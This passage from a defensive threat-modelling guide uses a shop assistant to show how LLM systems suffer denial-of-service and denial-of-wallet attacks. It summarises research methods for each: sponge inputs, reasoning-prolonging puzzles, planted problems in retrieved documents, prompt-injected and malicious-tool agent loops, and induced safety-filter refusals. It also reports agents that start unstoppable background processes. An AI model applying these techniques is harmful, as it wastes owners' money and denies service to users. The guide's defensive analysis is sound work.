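By July 2026 he had made one. In PHANTOM-B, Shostack argues that STRIDE may miss threats peculiar to language models, and offers eight prompts for the parts of a system that call one:

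- prompt injection
- hallucination, where the output conflicts with facts, arithmetic or common sense
- anthropomorphization, or treating the model as a thinking being that will feel guilt or respect a prohibition
- non-explainability, which matters when somebody has to justify a decision
- training issues, whether accidental or planted
- over-reliance on the model's output
- missing security engineering
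- biases

The list is for people who use a model, whether on their own machines or through a provider, not for those who train one. Shostack compares it to a photographer's fixed lens, which does one job well.

He has a good case on several of these. Suppose the shop assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return her shoes, when the real limit is 30. Nobody attacked anything, no data changed, and the assistant remained available. A team could go through all six STRIDE categories without being prompted to consider this failure. They could also miss an assistant that treats complaints in fluent English more generously than other complaints.

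The new list is much weaker on denial of service. None of its eight prompts mentions availability or cost. The closest is the one about missing security engineering, which Shostack calls a catch-all, and it mostly refers the team back to the methods it should already be using. A team that kept STRIDE for the databases and used only PHANTOM-B on the model would have nothing to remind it of the 22-cent email summary or the shared token quota. The team has to apply STRIDE to the model as well, as Shostack recommends.

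One argument for keeping the older categories is that authorization and availability still name the harm. "Prompt injection" describes how text influenced the model, but not whether anyone lost anything. The comment on Shostack's website that asks models to praise his courses is a prompt injection, and the worst it is likely to do is add praise to a summary. The shop's email works by the same mechanism and costs $80. An entry that reads "a customer's conversation can refund somebody else's order" also remains valid when the mechanism changes. The model might hallucinate the wrong order number with no attacker involved, and a check that the order belongs to the customer would stop that refund too.

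This reply doesn't fully answer Shostack's point, because naming a harm does little to help someone who can't imagine how it would happen. A developer who has never heard of indirect prompt injection may not read "elevation of privilege" and think of an attack through an email about shoes. It makes sense to use lists of mechanisms, such as PHANTOM-B, to find threats, and to record each threat by the property lost.

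### Classify by the property lost

The team should first write each threat as a plain sentence that says who acts, by what route, and what happens as a result. Then it can ask two things about the result:

- Can legitimate users still get acceptable service, at a cost the owner can keep paying? If not, the threat is denial of service.
- Has somebody brought about an action that the access rules don't allow them? If so, it is elevation of privilege.

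Each of the remaining STRIDE categories is also paired with its own property. *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* applies the same six pairs beyond ordinary software, to systems that combine computers with physical equipment.

| What happens | Property lost | Where to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten long email summaries use up the shop's tokens for the minute | Availability | Denial of service |
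| A thief with the shop's credential for the rented model runs up the bill | Authentication and availability | Spoofing, and denial of service in the form of denial of wallet |
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send messages until the mail account reaches its daily limit | Authorization and availability | Elevation of privilege and denial of service |
| An outsider breaks into the document store and changes the returns address on a help page | Integrity | Tampering |
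| The assistant invents a 60-day returns policy | None of the six | Hallucination, on the second list |

Some events need two entries because they need two remedies. In the runaway email case, a check on who may receive a message deals with the authorization failure, but a customer could still have the assistant email her own address until the allowance ran out. The shop also needs a limit on the number of messages, or a separate allowance for order confirmations.

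The team keeps the invented returns policy on its list even though it has no STRIDE letter. Shostack describes the items in PHANTOM-B as "prompts, rather than categories", and warns that a team may find a real threat and have trouble filing it. STRIDE is best used the same way. The team should ask both questions about every flow that crosses a boundary, including flows that already have an entry. It learns very little from counting the entries in each category. If two people can't agree on a letter after a minute or so, they can write down both and go on to the next flow.

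The severity of a threat shouldn't be inferred from its label, either. Marshall and colleagues rate every attack they compare to elevation of privilege "critical", and every one they compare to denial of service "important", which is lower. Moia and colleagues score each threat separately, but the result still depends heavily on the scale. They rate token wasting medium on CVSS and critical on OWASP's Risk Rating, another common method. They call their scores interpretations and leave out the effect on the business, which is most of the harm when a threat is to somebody's bill. In the shop, the forged refund costs $80 once. An attacker who keeps requesting long email summaries at the quota's full rate would cost the shop as much in a little over half an hour, and all the other customers would be waiting in the meantime.

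## Finding prompts that exhaust compute

The long email summary costs the shop about twenty times as much as an order query, although the customer's question is just as short. To find requests like this before an attacker does, the team needs to know what a server does for each token, because reading a token and writing one take different amounts of work.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

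A server handles a request in two phases, prefill and then decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, so a prompt of 3,000 tokens doesn't take 3,000 steps. During decode, the model generates its output one token at a time, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, give the main terms in the cost of each phase. Let P be the number of prompt tokens, N the number of generated tokens, and d the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. Then:

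- prefill work grows as P²d + Pd²
- decode work grows as NPd + N²d + Nd²

The terms with d² come from layers that process each token separately, so they grow in proportion to the number of tokens. The other terms come from attention, the step that relates each token to those before it. During decode, every new token attends to the prompt (NPd) and to the output so far (N²d). Attention is a small part of the work in a short request but a significant part in a very long one, where doubling the prompt more than doubles the work.

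Reasoning models add to N because they generate intermediate text, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Providers often hide this text from users but charge for it as output.

### The key-value cache

For attention, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token at each layer. One, the key, is what later tokens are compared with, and the other, the value, holds the information they draw on. Recomputing both for every new token would waste a great deal of work, so the server keeps them in memory until the request ends. This store is the key-value cache, and its size is:

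bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is for the key and the value. A head is one of several parallel attention units in a layer, and the head size is the length of its keys and values.

Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. A request with 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output uses about 0.46 gigabytes of memory by the time it finishes. One with 100,000 tokens of input and 30,000 of output uses 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold the weights plus either about 140 of the smaller requests or three of the larger ones.

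The larger request also keeps its memory for longer. On average during decode, it holds about 35 times as much cache as the smaller one, for 60 times as many steps. If every step took the same time, it would use roughly 2,000 times as much memory-time (memory multiplied by how long the request holds it). In practice, steps get slower as the cache grows, because the server has to load it for each one, and Liu and colleagues note that the time per token grows roughly with the total length.

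The shop rents its model, so the provider has to supply the memory. A team that runs its own model should put its own figures into the formula, because it may run out of memory long before it notices a higher bill.

### What the shop pays

The shop's bill is simpler to calculate than the server's workload because the provider charges a fixed price per token. The amplification factor is the cost of serving an attack request divided by the cost of serving an ordinary one.

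| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,000 | 500 | $0.011 | 1 |
| Long input only | 100,000 | 500 | $0.205 | 19 |
| Long output only | 3,000 | 30,000 | $0.306 | 28 |
| Both | 100,000 | 30,000 | $0.50 | 45 |

Amplification factors are hard to compare because some researchers count tokens, while others measure energy or delay. Liu and colleagues also report a ratio of about 287, which is the length of the output divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. In their survey of this research, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that this isn't an amplification factor in the usual sense, because it doesn't compare the attack with an ordinary request. An ordinary request can also have a high ratio if the prompt is short and the answer is much longer.

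### Oversized input

A customer can paste a long document into the assistant, and an outsider can send long emails for the search tool to retrieve. Neither needs to know anything about the model.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* includes oversized inputs and inputs that overflow the context window among its examples, but gives no measurements. For a rented model, the cost can be calculated from the price list. A request with 100,000 tokens of input and an ordinary answer costs the shop 19 times the usual amount.

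The delay to other users is harder to predict. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called Fill and Squeeze, in which someone with ordinary access sends prompts that fill the server's shared key-value cache. Other requests then wait for memory, and the server repeatedly interrupts work it has already begun. The attack increased the wait for the first token of an answer by a factor of 20 to 280. In the configurations tested, it did more damage than long outputs alone. A customer could therefore wait much longer without any change in the shop's bill.

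### Answers that run to the limit

A model normally stops when it generates a special end marker. If it never generates one, it continues until it reaches a configured limit. Several attacks are therefore designed to make the end marker less likely.

One of them, Engorgio, requires the target model's weights. The attacker uses them to calculate which prompt will suppress the marker. According to Gu and colleagues, the resulting prompts made open models produce outputs 2 to 13 times as long, usually reaching over 90% of the limit. The same prompts lengthened the outputs of fine-tuned versions of the target by only 1.5 to 2.5 times.

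Liu and colleagues tried Engorgio prompts on ten models without using those models' weights to tailor the prompts. The three sets of prompts produced outputs averaging between 282 and 731 tokens. The same models averaged 1,158 tokens on short factual questions, so the attack achieved nothing useful. An outsider without the weights of the shop's model probably can't do much with this method.

AutoDoS needs only the ability to send queries, and its developers reported that it slowed responses by a factor of more than 250. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the responses it triggered averaged 11,585 tokens overall and 32,285 on Claude 4.5, the longest average of any attack they tried on that model. But its prompts were over 5,000 tokens long, and a simple detector flagged all of them.

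A very large factor may depend more on the output limit than on the attack. If an ordinary answer is 500 tokens and the limit is 30,000, any attack that reaches the limit multiplies the output by 60. Gu and colleagues cite a study of machine translation that found 1,370 of 1,455 public models had a maximum output of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. Changing a single character or token in the input was enough to raise processing time by between 85% and 3,153% on the three systems tested.

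### Sponge examples

This line of research began with *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). A sponge example is an input of ordinary size that makes a model use as much time or energy as possible. The researchers kept the number of characters fixed, so any increase in time or energy use had to come from the content.

Part of the increase comes from the way software splits text into tokens. Common words get one token each, while unfamiliar strings break into many. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "athazagoraphobia", the fear of being forgotten, which becomes four tokens. With one typing mistake, it becomes seven, although it still has 16 letters. Odd inputs can also make a translation model produce much longer outputs, which has a larger effect. Separately, some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and some inputs reduce that saving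 by leaving fewer zeros to skip.

To find sponge examples, the researchers used a genetic algorithm. They started with a pool of random texts, measured the cost of each, and kept the most expensive tenth. They then joined pieces of these texts together, changed some words at random, and repeated the process. They considered three kinds of attacker:

- **With the model's weights**, the attacker could estimate the cost of each text directly. Inputs of size 15 raised energy use by 26 to 31 times on three models translating into German or Russian, and processing time by 23 to 26 times. On a model translating into French, the increase in energy was only about fourfold.
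- **With queries and a stopwatch**, the attacker could run the same search on a service without seeing inside it. The researchers did this to Microsoft Azure's translator with inputs of 50 characters, and response time rose from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds.
- **With no access to the target beforehand**, the attacker had to reuse inputs found on another model. These raised time and energy by roughly 1.6 to 3.3 times.

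The Azure result, a factor of 6,000, calls for some caution because it compares the slowest responses under attack with the average for ordinary text, and because the researchers didn't know whether Azure was caching translations or using other shortcuts. It shows that an outsider could slow down a commercial service in 2020, but it gives little indication of what the extra work cost Microsoft.

The same translation models used 1.4 to 2.8 times as much energy on unoptimised random strings of characters as on natural text. The shop therefore can't rely on a character limit to limit tokens.

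*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), another survey, notes that genetic algorithms, which search by query, are already slow and get slower as they succeed, because the target takes longer to respond to each new attempt.

Newer attacks cause delay without adding tokens. Some models send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, which may run on different chips. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that uses repetitive text to make the model send every token to the same experts. This overloads the chips holding those experts while the others sit idle. The attack made responses from the open model Mixtral 8x7B take about three times as long.

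### Puzzles that prolong reasoning

An attacker can make a reasoning model use a lot of compute by asking a question that seems to need a lot of thought, and no longer has to stop the model from finishing.

Liu and colleagues trained a small open model to write such questions, aiming for short puzzles that read like ordinary English so that detectors would miss them. Waiting for a victim model to finish each puzzle took up to 191 seconds, so they built a predictor that estimates the length of an open model's reasoning from its internal state in about 0.2 milliseconds. The attacker therefore needs the weights of one open model during training, but can then send the puzzles to any service.

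They tested the puzzles on seven open models and three hosted ones. With puzzles of up to 256 tokens, the models generated 18,759 tokens on average. Among the hosted models, Claude 4.5 generated 24,701 tokens, Gemini 3 generated 21,646, and GPT-5 generated only 6,783. Detectors that checked for unnatural text or used another model to judge the input flagged only 0.2% of the puzzles.

Liu and colleagues describe this as six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary queries produce, but that figure depends on averaging two sets of ordinary questions. The factor is about 16 compared with short factual questions and about 4.4 compared with trickier reasoning questions. If a puzzle had the average effect on the shop's model, the request would cost about 19 cents, or 18 times the ordinary amount.

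Questions asked without malicious intent can also be expensive. Problems from a 2024 mathematics competition for school students produced 11,926 tokens on average, nearly two thirds as many as the trained puzzles. A customer who uses the shop assistant for maths homework could therefore cost the shop about 12 cents a question.

### Reasoning that a stranger plants

An attacker who can't talk to the assistant may still be able to prolong its reasoning. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) put distracting problems into documents that an application retrieves. The problems are unrelated to the user's question, but the surrounding text gives the model a plausible reason to solve them. The model then answers the user as usual. The attacker needs to be able to edit something the application reads and to query the target model or a similar one while preparing the text.

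Across three models, Sudoku puzzles used about 21,000 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad used about 9,000, even though they are harder. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models keep reasoning when a task has many small steps they can check, and stop sooner when they can't check their progress.

The main experiment added one general-purpose problem to the source documents for several sets of questions and tested nine models. FreshQA and SQuAD are both sets of factual questions, but the FreshQA prompts were much longer because they included whole web articles. The table gives average reasoning tokens for six of the models.

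| Model | FreshQA: before and after | Factor | SQuAD: before and after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 13 | 160 → 7,440 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 13 | 160 → 6,120 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 6 | 220 → 4,450 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 6 | 150 → 2,940 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 5 | 140 → 2,870 | 20 |
| Mistral's reasoning model | 1,050 → 3,600 | 3 | 260 → 3,490 | 13 |

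o1 did about the same amount of extra reasoning on both sets. The factor people tend to quote, 46, is for SQuAD, and it is larger because o1 did so little reasoning there beforehand. The factors also leave out the cost of input. At the shop's prices, o1's FreshQA requests would become about 4 times as expensive rather than 13, because the long articles already made up most of the cost. Its SQuAD requests would become about 34 times as expensive. Adding 7,000 reasoning tokens to the shop's ordinary request would add 7 cents to its cost, making the request about seven times as expensive.

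Most answers were still correct. GPT-5's accuracy on FreshQA fell from 84% to 80%, and o1's rose slightly. Some drops were larger, such as Claude 3.7's from 80% to 66% on a set of murder mysteries, so the attack can sometimes be noticed. In the shop, though, a customer whose question retrieved a stranger's email would probably get a good answer a little late and have no reason to complain.

The planted text often works on models other than the one the attacker used to prepare it. Text prepared on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by a factor of 12, slightly more than text prepared on DeepSeek-R1 itself did. Text prepared on the smaller o1-mini increased o1's reasoning by a factor of only 2.9.

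A 2026 revision of the study adds coding agents, which read files from strangers. Reasoning tokens rose by up to 2.8 times in Claude Code, 4.3 times in Codex and 12.7 times in OpenCode (the abstract gives 17). Kumar and colleagues also argue that newer models are more vulnerable, because Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 2.3 times as many tokens under attack as Claude 3.7. The trend is less clear than that suggests, because the older o1 used about twice as many tokens under attack as GPT-5. A newer model that reasons more about everything could also use more tokens under attack without having a higher amplification factor.

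*OverThink* and *ReasoningBomb* each report weak results for the other's attack. Kumar and colleagues measured an increase of only 1.12 times when they used ReasoningBomb on o1. Liu and colleagues got an average of 7,928 tokens from OverThink, less than half of what their own puzzles produced, although OverThink did better on GPT-5. The setting probably explains part of this, because Liu and colleagues designed ReasoningBomb's puzzles to be the user's question, whereas Kumar and colleagues designed OverThink's to sit inside a document while the model answers something else. The shop needs to consider both settings because it receives questions from customers and emails from strangers.

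Gu and colleagues report that ThinkTrap, which only requires the ability to query the model, used 50 to 100 times as many tokens as standard requests. *CODE* (2026) also poisons retrieved documents, and uses contradictions to prolong the model's deliberation. Planted text can increase token use even when a model doesn't reason. In another attack covered by the survey, poisoned documents led to abnormally long answers and up to 13.1 times as many tokens.

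### Images and audio

Images can have the same effects as text. The early sponge examples included images that left fewer zeros for specialised chips to skip. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) explains that one method of making sponge examples requires the model's weights, but the genetic algorithm doesn't. The effect on image classifiers is small and disputed. According to Gu and colleagues, a later study couldn't reproduce the original results and measured an energy increase of at most about 3%.

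Images have a much larger effect on models that describe them in words, because the output can get longer. In the Verbose Images experiment, researchers altered pictures so that four such models would produce long, repetitive descriptions. Outputs became about eight times as long on average, and delays grew by 2 to 24 times, depending on the model. A later attack worked through a hosted interface, without access to the weights, but made outputs at most 2.3 times as long.

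Kumar and colleagues used a simpler method that required no access to the model's weights. They added irrelevant details to pictures, such as an unusual art style or labels in another language, and asked plain questions about the main subject. Reasoning tokens rose 1.5 times in Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2 times in GPT-5 and 2.7 times in Kimi K2.6. The test used only 15 original pictures and 15 altered ones, so the differences between models may not mean much.

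Gu and colleagues describe small changes to audio recordings that made speech recognition up to 40 times slower by lengthening the transcript. The shop assistant currently accepts only text. If the shop lets customers send photographs of damaged goods or leave voice messages, the team should repeat this part of the analysis.

### What an output cap stops

An output cap makes the server stop after a set number of generated tokens. Gu and colleagues point out that asking the model to be brief is not a cap, because the model may still generate a long answer. Suppose the shop sets a cap of 1,000 tokens, including hidden reasoning. A request with 3,000 tokens of input can then cost at most 1.6 cents, whatever the prompt contains. A request with 100,000 tokens of input can still cost 21 cents, because the provider must process the input before generating anything.

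| Attack | What the attacker needs | Evidence from hosted services | What remains under an output cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized input | A way to get text into the prompt | Follows from the price list | The full cost of the input |
| Engorgio | The weights of the target or a close relative | No useful effect in tests by Liu and colleagues | Very little |
| Sponge examples | Weights for the large energy factors, or many timed queries | Slowed Azure's translator in 2020 | Extra input tokens from odd text |
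| Trained puzzles | One open model's weights for training, then ordinary access | Worked on Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 | Requests that use the whole allowance |
| Planted problems | Control of text the application retrieves | Worked on models from several providers | Requests that may run out before the answer |
| Repetitive text that overloads experts | Ordinary access | Tested on an open model | The delay in processing the input |

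The cap limits the shop's spending, but the customer may still get no answer if a planted problem uses up the allowance during reasoning. Kumar and colleagues warn that users can end up paying for an incomplete or empty response. In the shop, such a response would cost less than 2 cents.

Caps also leave attackers room to waste computing time below the limit. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that received short factual questions, and replaced 10% of them with their puzzles. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, the puzzles took up 64% of the computing time and the server handled half as many honest requests. With a cap of 4,000, they took up 27%, and the server handled 28.5% fewer honest requests. The simulated server handled one request at a time, whereas real services usually process many together, so the exact percentages won't carry over. The puzzles should still take up a disproportionate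 share of computing time on real services, because even 4,000 tokens is several times what a short factual question needs.

### Questions for each input

The team can now go back to the diagram and ask the following about every flow that ends in a prompt:

- **How many tokens could this flow add to one call?** The team should count tokens rather than characters, and include whatever the tools return. In the shop, the search tool can add far more than a customer would ever type.
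- **How long could the output become as a result?** The answer should include hidden reasoning. If nobody has set a limit, the provider's maximum applies.
- **Does the writer need to be present when the model reads the text?** A customer has to ask a question each time, whereas one stored email can make many customers' requests expensive.
- **Does the attack depend on the model's weights?** If the shop switches from a rented model to an open one, the answer changes, and the team should look again at attacks it had ruled out.
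- **Does another model read the input as well?** Gu and colleagues describe attacks on the models that screen inputs for danger, which made them use 13 to 63 times as many tokens. A detector that the shop adds to catch prompt injection needs its own row in the table of metered parts.
- **What would the worst request cost, and how does that compare with an ordinary one?** The team should work this out with the prices and limits actually in force, then write both amounts next to the flow.
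- **Who else would have to wait?** For a rented model, the answer depends on the shared quota. For one the team runs itself, it also depends on how many requests fit in the key-value cache.
- **Could anybody tell afterwards which input was responsible?** The customer may see a normal answer, so the shop needs a record of input, output and reasoning tokens for each request, along with the documents that went into it.

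## Finding agent loops, runaway bills and wrongful refusals

An output cap limits the cost of one call to the model, but an agent can make many calls. An attacker can keep the agent calling without sending a flood of traffic or an enormous prompt. A thief can likewise spend from the shop's account, and somebody else can get a safety filter to turn customers away. For each of these threats, the team should also work out what would appear in the logs, because bugs and busy days can leave similar entries.

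### What a loop costs

The agent program resends the whole conversation at every step, including old tool results. Let c be the number of tokens in the first call, a the number that each step adds (the model's output plus the tool's result), and n the number of steps. The first call has c tokens of input, the second has c + a, the third has c + 2a, and so on. The total input is:

n·c + a·n(n−1)/2

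The table uses the shop's prices, with c = 3,000, a = 2,000 and 500 output tokens a step.

| Steps | Total input tokens | Cost of the run | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | $0.011 | 1 |
| 5 | 35,000 | $0.095 | 9 |
| 10 | 120,000 | $0.29 | 26 |
| 20 | 440,000 | $0.98 | 89 |
| 40 | 1,680,000 | $3.56 | 324 |

A 40-step run costs 3.6 times as much as a 20-step run because the second term grows roughly with the square of n. No single step stands out, though. The twentieth call has 41,000 input tokens and costs less than 9 cents.

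These figures leave out caching. Some providers charge less for input they have recently processed. If the shop paid a tenth of the usual price for the repeated part of each prompt, the 20-step run would cost about 26 cents, which is still 24 times the ordinary amount.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula and test what a malicious tool could do with it. Their tool returned plausible results padded with extra text, along with a reason to call it again. Among the sessions they could price, the most expensive of 69 attacks cost $3.40 and the median cost 72 cents, while the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents. They also report a ratio of 14,293, which is all the input in a session divided by the input in the first call. An ordinary session with many steps would have a high ratio too, so the dollar figures are more useful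 to the shop.

### Tools and documents that prolong a run

Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The program that provides the tools is called a tool server. If the shop adds a delivery company's parcel-tracking tool, whoever controls the company's tool server can influence how many calls the assistant makes.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered ordinary tool servers so that a model had to call them several times, writing out a long list of numbers each time, before they returned the genuine result. In a simulator, six models generated an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per question. On one set of questions, Llama 3.3 still completed the task 96% of the time under attack, compared with 98% normally. The other models did so 76% to 92% of the time. Programs that monitored the runs for suspicious behaviour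 flagged fewer than 3% of them.

The largest amplification factor was 658, for Mistral Large, which ordinarily needed only 87 tokens. The smallest was 66, for Seed-32B, which ordinarily needed about 1,300. But Seed-32B generated 85,000 tokens under attack and Mistral Large 57,000, so at the shop's prices the attack on Seed-32B would cost more.

The effect was much smaller outside the simulator. *Clawdrain* (2026) used a similar trick in a malicious OpenClaw skill, a package of instructions that users install for the agent. According to Zhang and colleagues, it multiplied token use by 6 to 7 in a realistic deployment, and by about 9 in a configuration where the attack failed. Zhou and colleagues counted only output tokens, so the figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable. Even so, a team estimating its own risk should give more weight to the *Clawdrain* results.

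An attacker who controls only a document can also prolong a run by making the task seem unfinished. In *Breaking Agents* (2025), researchers used prompt injection to set off repetitive loops, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a success rate of over 80% for such attacks. Those loops often made the task fail, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so somebody would probably notice. In *LoopTrap* (2026), Xu, Zhu and colleagues instead tried to leave the answer unchanged and interfere only with the model's judgement of its own progress. They planted text that, for example, misstated how much work remained.

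Across eight models and 60 tasks, fixed texts made runs 2.33 times as long on average. Texts tailored to each model's habits made them 3.57 times as long on average, with a peak of 25 times. The tools were simulated here too. The texts had less effect on tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, than on open-ended ones. In the shop, "Go through my old emails and find anything that might help my complaint" lacks the obvious stopping point of "Where is my order?"

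### A loop that tells the truth

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardest case to classify. The attacker is a customer of a company that sells access to a business agent for a fixed fee, so the company pays for any extra calls. The customer submits a tool that reports whether a background job, such as updating the staff directory, has finished. He then asks the agent to do an ordinary task and to confirm that the background job is complete before it stops. The tool reports the status accurately, but other changes keep arriving, so the job stays unfinished and the agent keeps checking.

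In one test, the agent had to create a chat channel and post a message. The number of tool calls rose from five to the limit of 200 with an open Qwen model, and from five to 26 with Claude Sonnet 5. The largest increase in any test was from 29 requests to about 2,720, also with Sonnet 5. Five commercial and open-source scanners examined 22 of the attack tools and flagged none.

Yu and colleagues repeated the test with the same prompt and tool and a limit of 40 rounds, while varying the state of the directory. When the update had already finished, the agent made five calls. When ten more changes arrived and then stopped, it made 37 calls and ended normally. When changes kept arriving, it reached the limit.

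The customer asked for confirmation, and the agent was trying to provide it. Whether this was an attack therefore depends on the customer's intention, which the logs don't record. The researchers simulated the directory's status, and their checks covered the original task but not the added request for confirmation. The result shows that an agent can waste calls while every component works properly, but not how often customers would find a suitable background job.

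### Bugs that produce the same loop

Loops also happen without an attacker. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep making expensive calls with no effective limit. The scanner reported 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. One project kept calling the model as long as each response included a request for another web search. Most agent frameworks provide a limit on steps, but developers had left it out, set it badly, or put it somewhere that didn't cover the loop.

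That is under 1% of the projects, but the scanner looked only for flaws visible in the code, and the researchers don't say how many it missed. AgentDoS, which Zhang and colleagues cite, instead generated inputs automatically and found 36 ways to exhaust resources in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

*Agents of Chaos* describes agents with access to email, a chat service and files. They fell into long conversations that used up resources, and in response to harmless requests they started background processes with no condition for stopping. Such a process can keep adding to the bill after the conversation ends, so the conversation's log may look normal.

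### How a loop shows in the logs

The first sign of an agent loop is usually a conversation whose step count keeps rising although the customer has typed nothing new. The input grows with each step, but no answer arrives. The shop can see this only if it records steps and tokens for each conversation, because a count of the customer's messages would show only one message.

Zhang and colleagues watched for sudden growth instead. One version of their rule raises an alarm when a step adds more than 10,000 tokens, or when it adds more than 2,000 tokens and more than three times the size of the first prompt. It raised false alarms in only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs, but it would work poorly for the shop. The 20-step loop in the table would never trigger the rule because it adds exactly 2,000 tokens per step. The honest customer who wants a summary of her old emails would trigger it, because her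 request adds nearly 98,000 tokens in one step. The researchers also built slow-growing attacks like the loop, and needed limits on steps, prompt size and total spending to catch them.

To tell an attack from a bug, the team can look for what the long runs have in common. A bug often starts with a new release and affects ordinary questions from unrelated customers. An attack through a tool or an email affects the conversations that used that tool or retrieved that email. The team can replay one of these conversations in a test system without the suspect item and see whether it ends normally. In a legitimate long task, the agent is working through new material, so the tool results usually differ from one step to the next. Repeated calls with the same arguments and nearly the same results suggest a loop, but the agent may also be waiting for something real, as Yu and colleagues' directory example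 shows.

### Metered bills and stolen credentials

Denial of wallet is older than language models. Zhang and colleagues trace the term to research on serverless computing, where customers pay each time their code runs. The shop's customers pay nothing to use the assistant, so a customer who starts a 98-cent loop loses only the time it took to type the question.

The best-documented losses come from accidents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, reported between 2023 and 2026 by users of 21 frameworks and related projects. Each case rests on a public bug report with a quotation from a user or maintainer. In the most expensive case, one user reported about $2,150 (€2,000) of unintended spending. The paper also lists 47 related entries, such as requests for a spending limit that a framework lacked. Retries are the largest group, with 27 of the 110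 total entries. In a typical retry case, a program repeats a failed call, at a few cents each time, until somebody notices.

Khan searched for projects with this kind of problem, so the collection can't show how common overspending is, and it leaves out closed products. But it shows that a single faulty program can spend over $2,000 without anybody trying to make it do so. At the shop's prices, that would pay for about 2,200 of the 20-step loops.

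A thief with the shop's model credential can spend the shop's money without going through the assistant. At the shop's quota of a million input tokens a minute, input could cost $2 a minute, or $2,880 a day, and output would add to that. An attacker who wants to hurt the shop would use the whole quota, which would also lock out its customers. A thief who wants free use of the model, or who resells access to it, would probably use less to go unnoticed for longer.

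OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption cites a security incident at Sourcegraph, which makes code search tools. The reference's title describes manipulated API limits and a denial-of-service attack. Limits are only useful if the attacker can't change them, so the team should list the credential that controls the shop's limits as an asset, alongside the one used to spend its money.

A stolen credential first shows up as a difference between the tokens the agent program logged and the tokens the provider billed. If the program logged 40 million tokens yesterday and the provider billed 55 million, something else used the other 15 million. Heavy legitimate use would raise both totals. The assistant's own logs would look normal, because the thief never used the assistant. A small difference is normal because, as Khan notes, a provider may leave out the final token count when a program cancels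 a response partway through. A larger one could come from a developer's test script that uses the same credential. The team should ask about that first, then check whether the unexplained calls came from unfamiliar addresses or requested a model that the shop doesn't use.

### One quota for every customer

Loops can quickly use up the token quota that the shop's customers share. If three customers' 20-step loops finish within the same minute, they need 1.32 million input tokens, which is more than the quota allows. The provider then refuses further calls, including those for a customer asking where her parcel is, until the quota refills.

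The refusals can make matters worse if the agent program retries each refused call immediately. Every waiting customer then adds more calls, and many of them arrive together when the quota refills. The log ends up with thousands of errors, mostly from retries.

A team that runs its own model has the same problem with memory and processing time. When Zhou and colleagues ran an ordinary workload on the same machines as their attack, the workload's speed fell by about half. In the worst case they highlight, it fell from 4,001 to 1,417 tokens a second. Nobody received a refusal, so customers would only have noticed that the service was slow.

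The first entries in the log are usually "too many requests" errors from the provider, spread across many customers. These errors show which customers lost service, but not who used up the provider's limit. To find the cause, the team should add up the tokens each customer used in the minutes before the errors began. If a stored email is prolonging everyone's conversations, no single customer will stand out, so the team should also add up tokens by retrieved document.

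When the shop is busy with real customers, such as on the first morning of a sale, it takes more orders and each customer uses about as many tokens as usual. An attacker with many accounts could imitate the extra customers and their normal token use, but would have to buy things to imitate the extra orders. A bug usually raises the tokens per conversation for nearly everyone, starting at a particular moment, often a release.

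### Refusals caused by someone else's text

Many systems put a safety filter, often a smaller language model, in front of the main model to read each request and reject any that look dangerous. People usually worry about harmful requests that get through, but an attacker can also exploit false positives, where the filter rejects harmless requests.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes two ways an attacker can cause false positives in a safety filter. In the first, the attacker finds text that the filter wrongly classifies as unsafe and gets it into other people's requests. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) breaks this method into three steps. The attacker adds the text to a prompt template, the ready-made wording that a program puts around each question. Users then unknowingly send requests containing the text. The filter classifies each request as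 unsafe, and the server rejects it. The second way is to poison the filter's fine-tuning so that it classifies something harmless as unsafe.

The researchers ran these attacks on their own computers with public datasets, so their results show that the method can work, not that anybody has used it against a real service. They note that a user can remove the threat by inspecting the program and its configuration files, but that wouldn't help the shop if the text were in a stored email. A stranger could send the shop an email about returns that contains such text. If the shop's filter reads the whole prompt, including search results, any customer whose question retrieved that email would get a refusal. The study didn't test this route, but the filter would receive the same kind of text. A filter that reads only the customer's own words would avoid this attack but would also miss prompt injections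 in emails.

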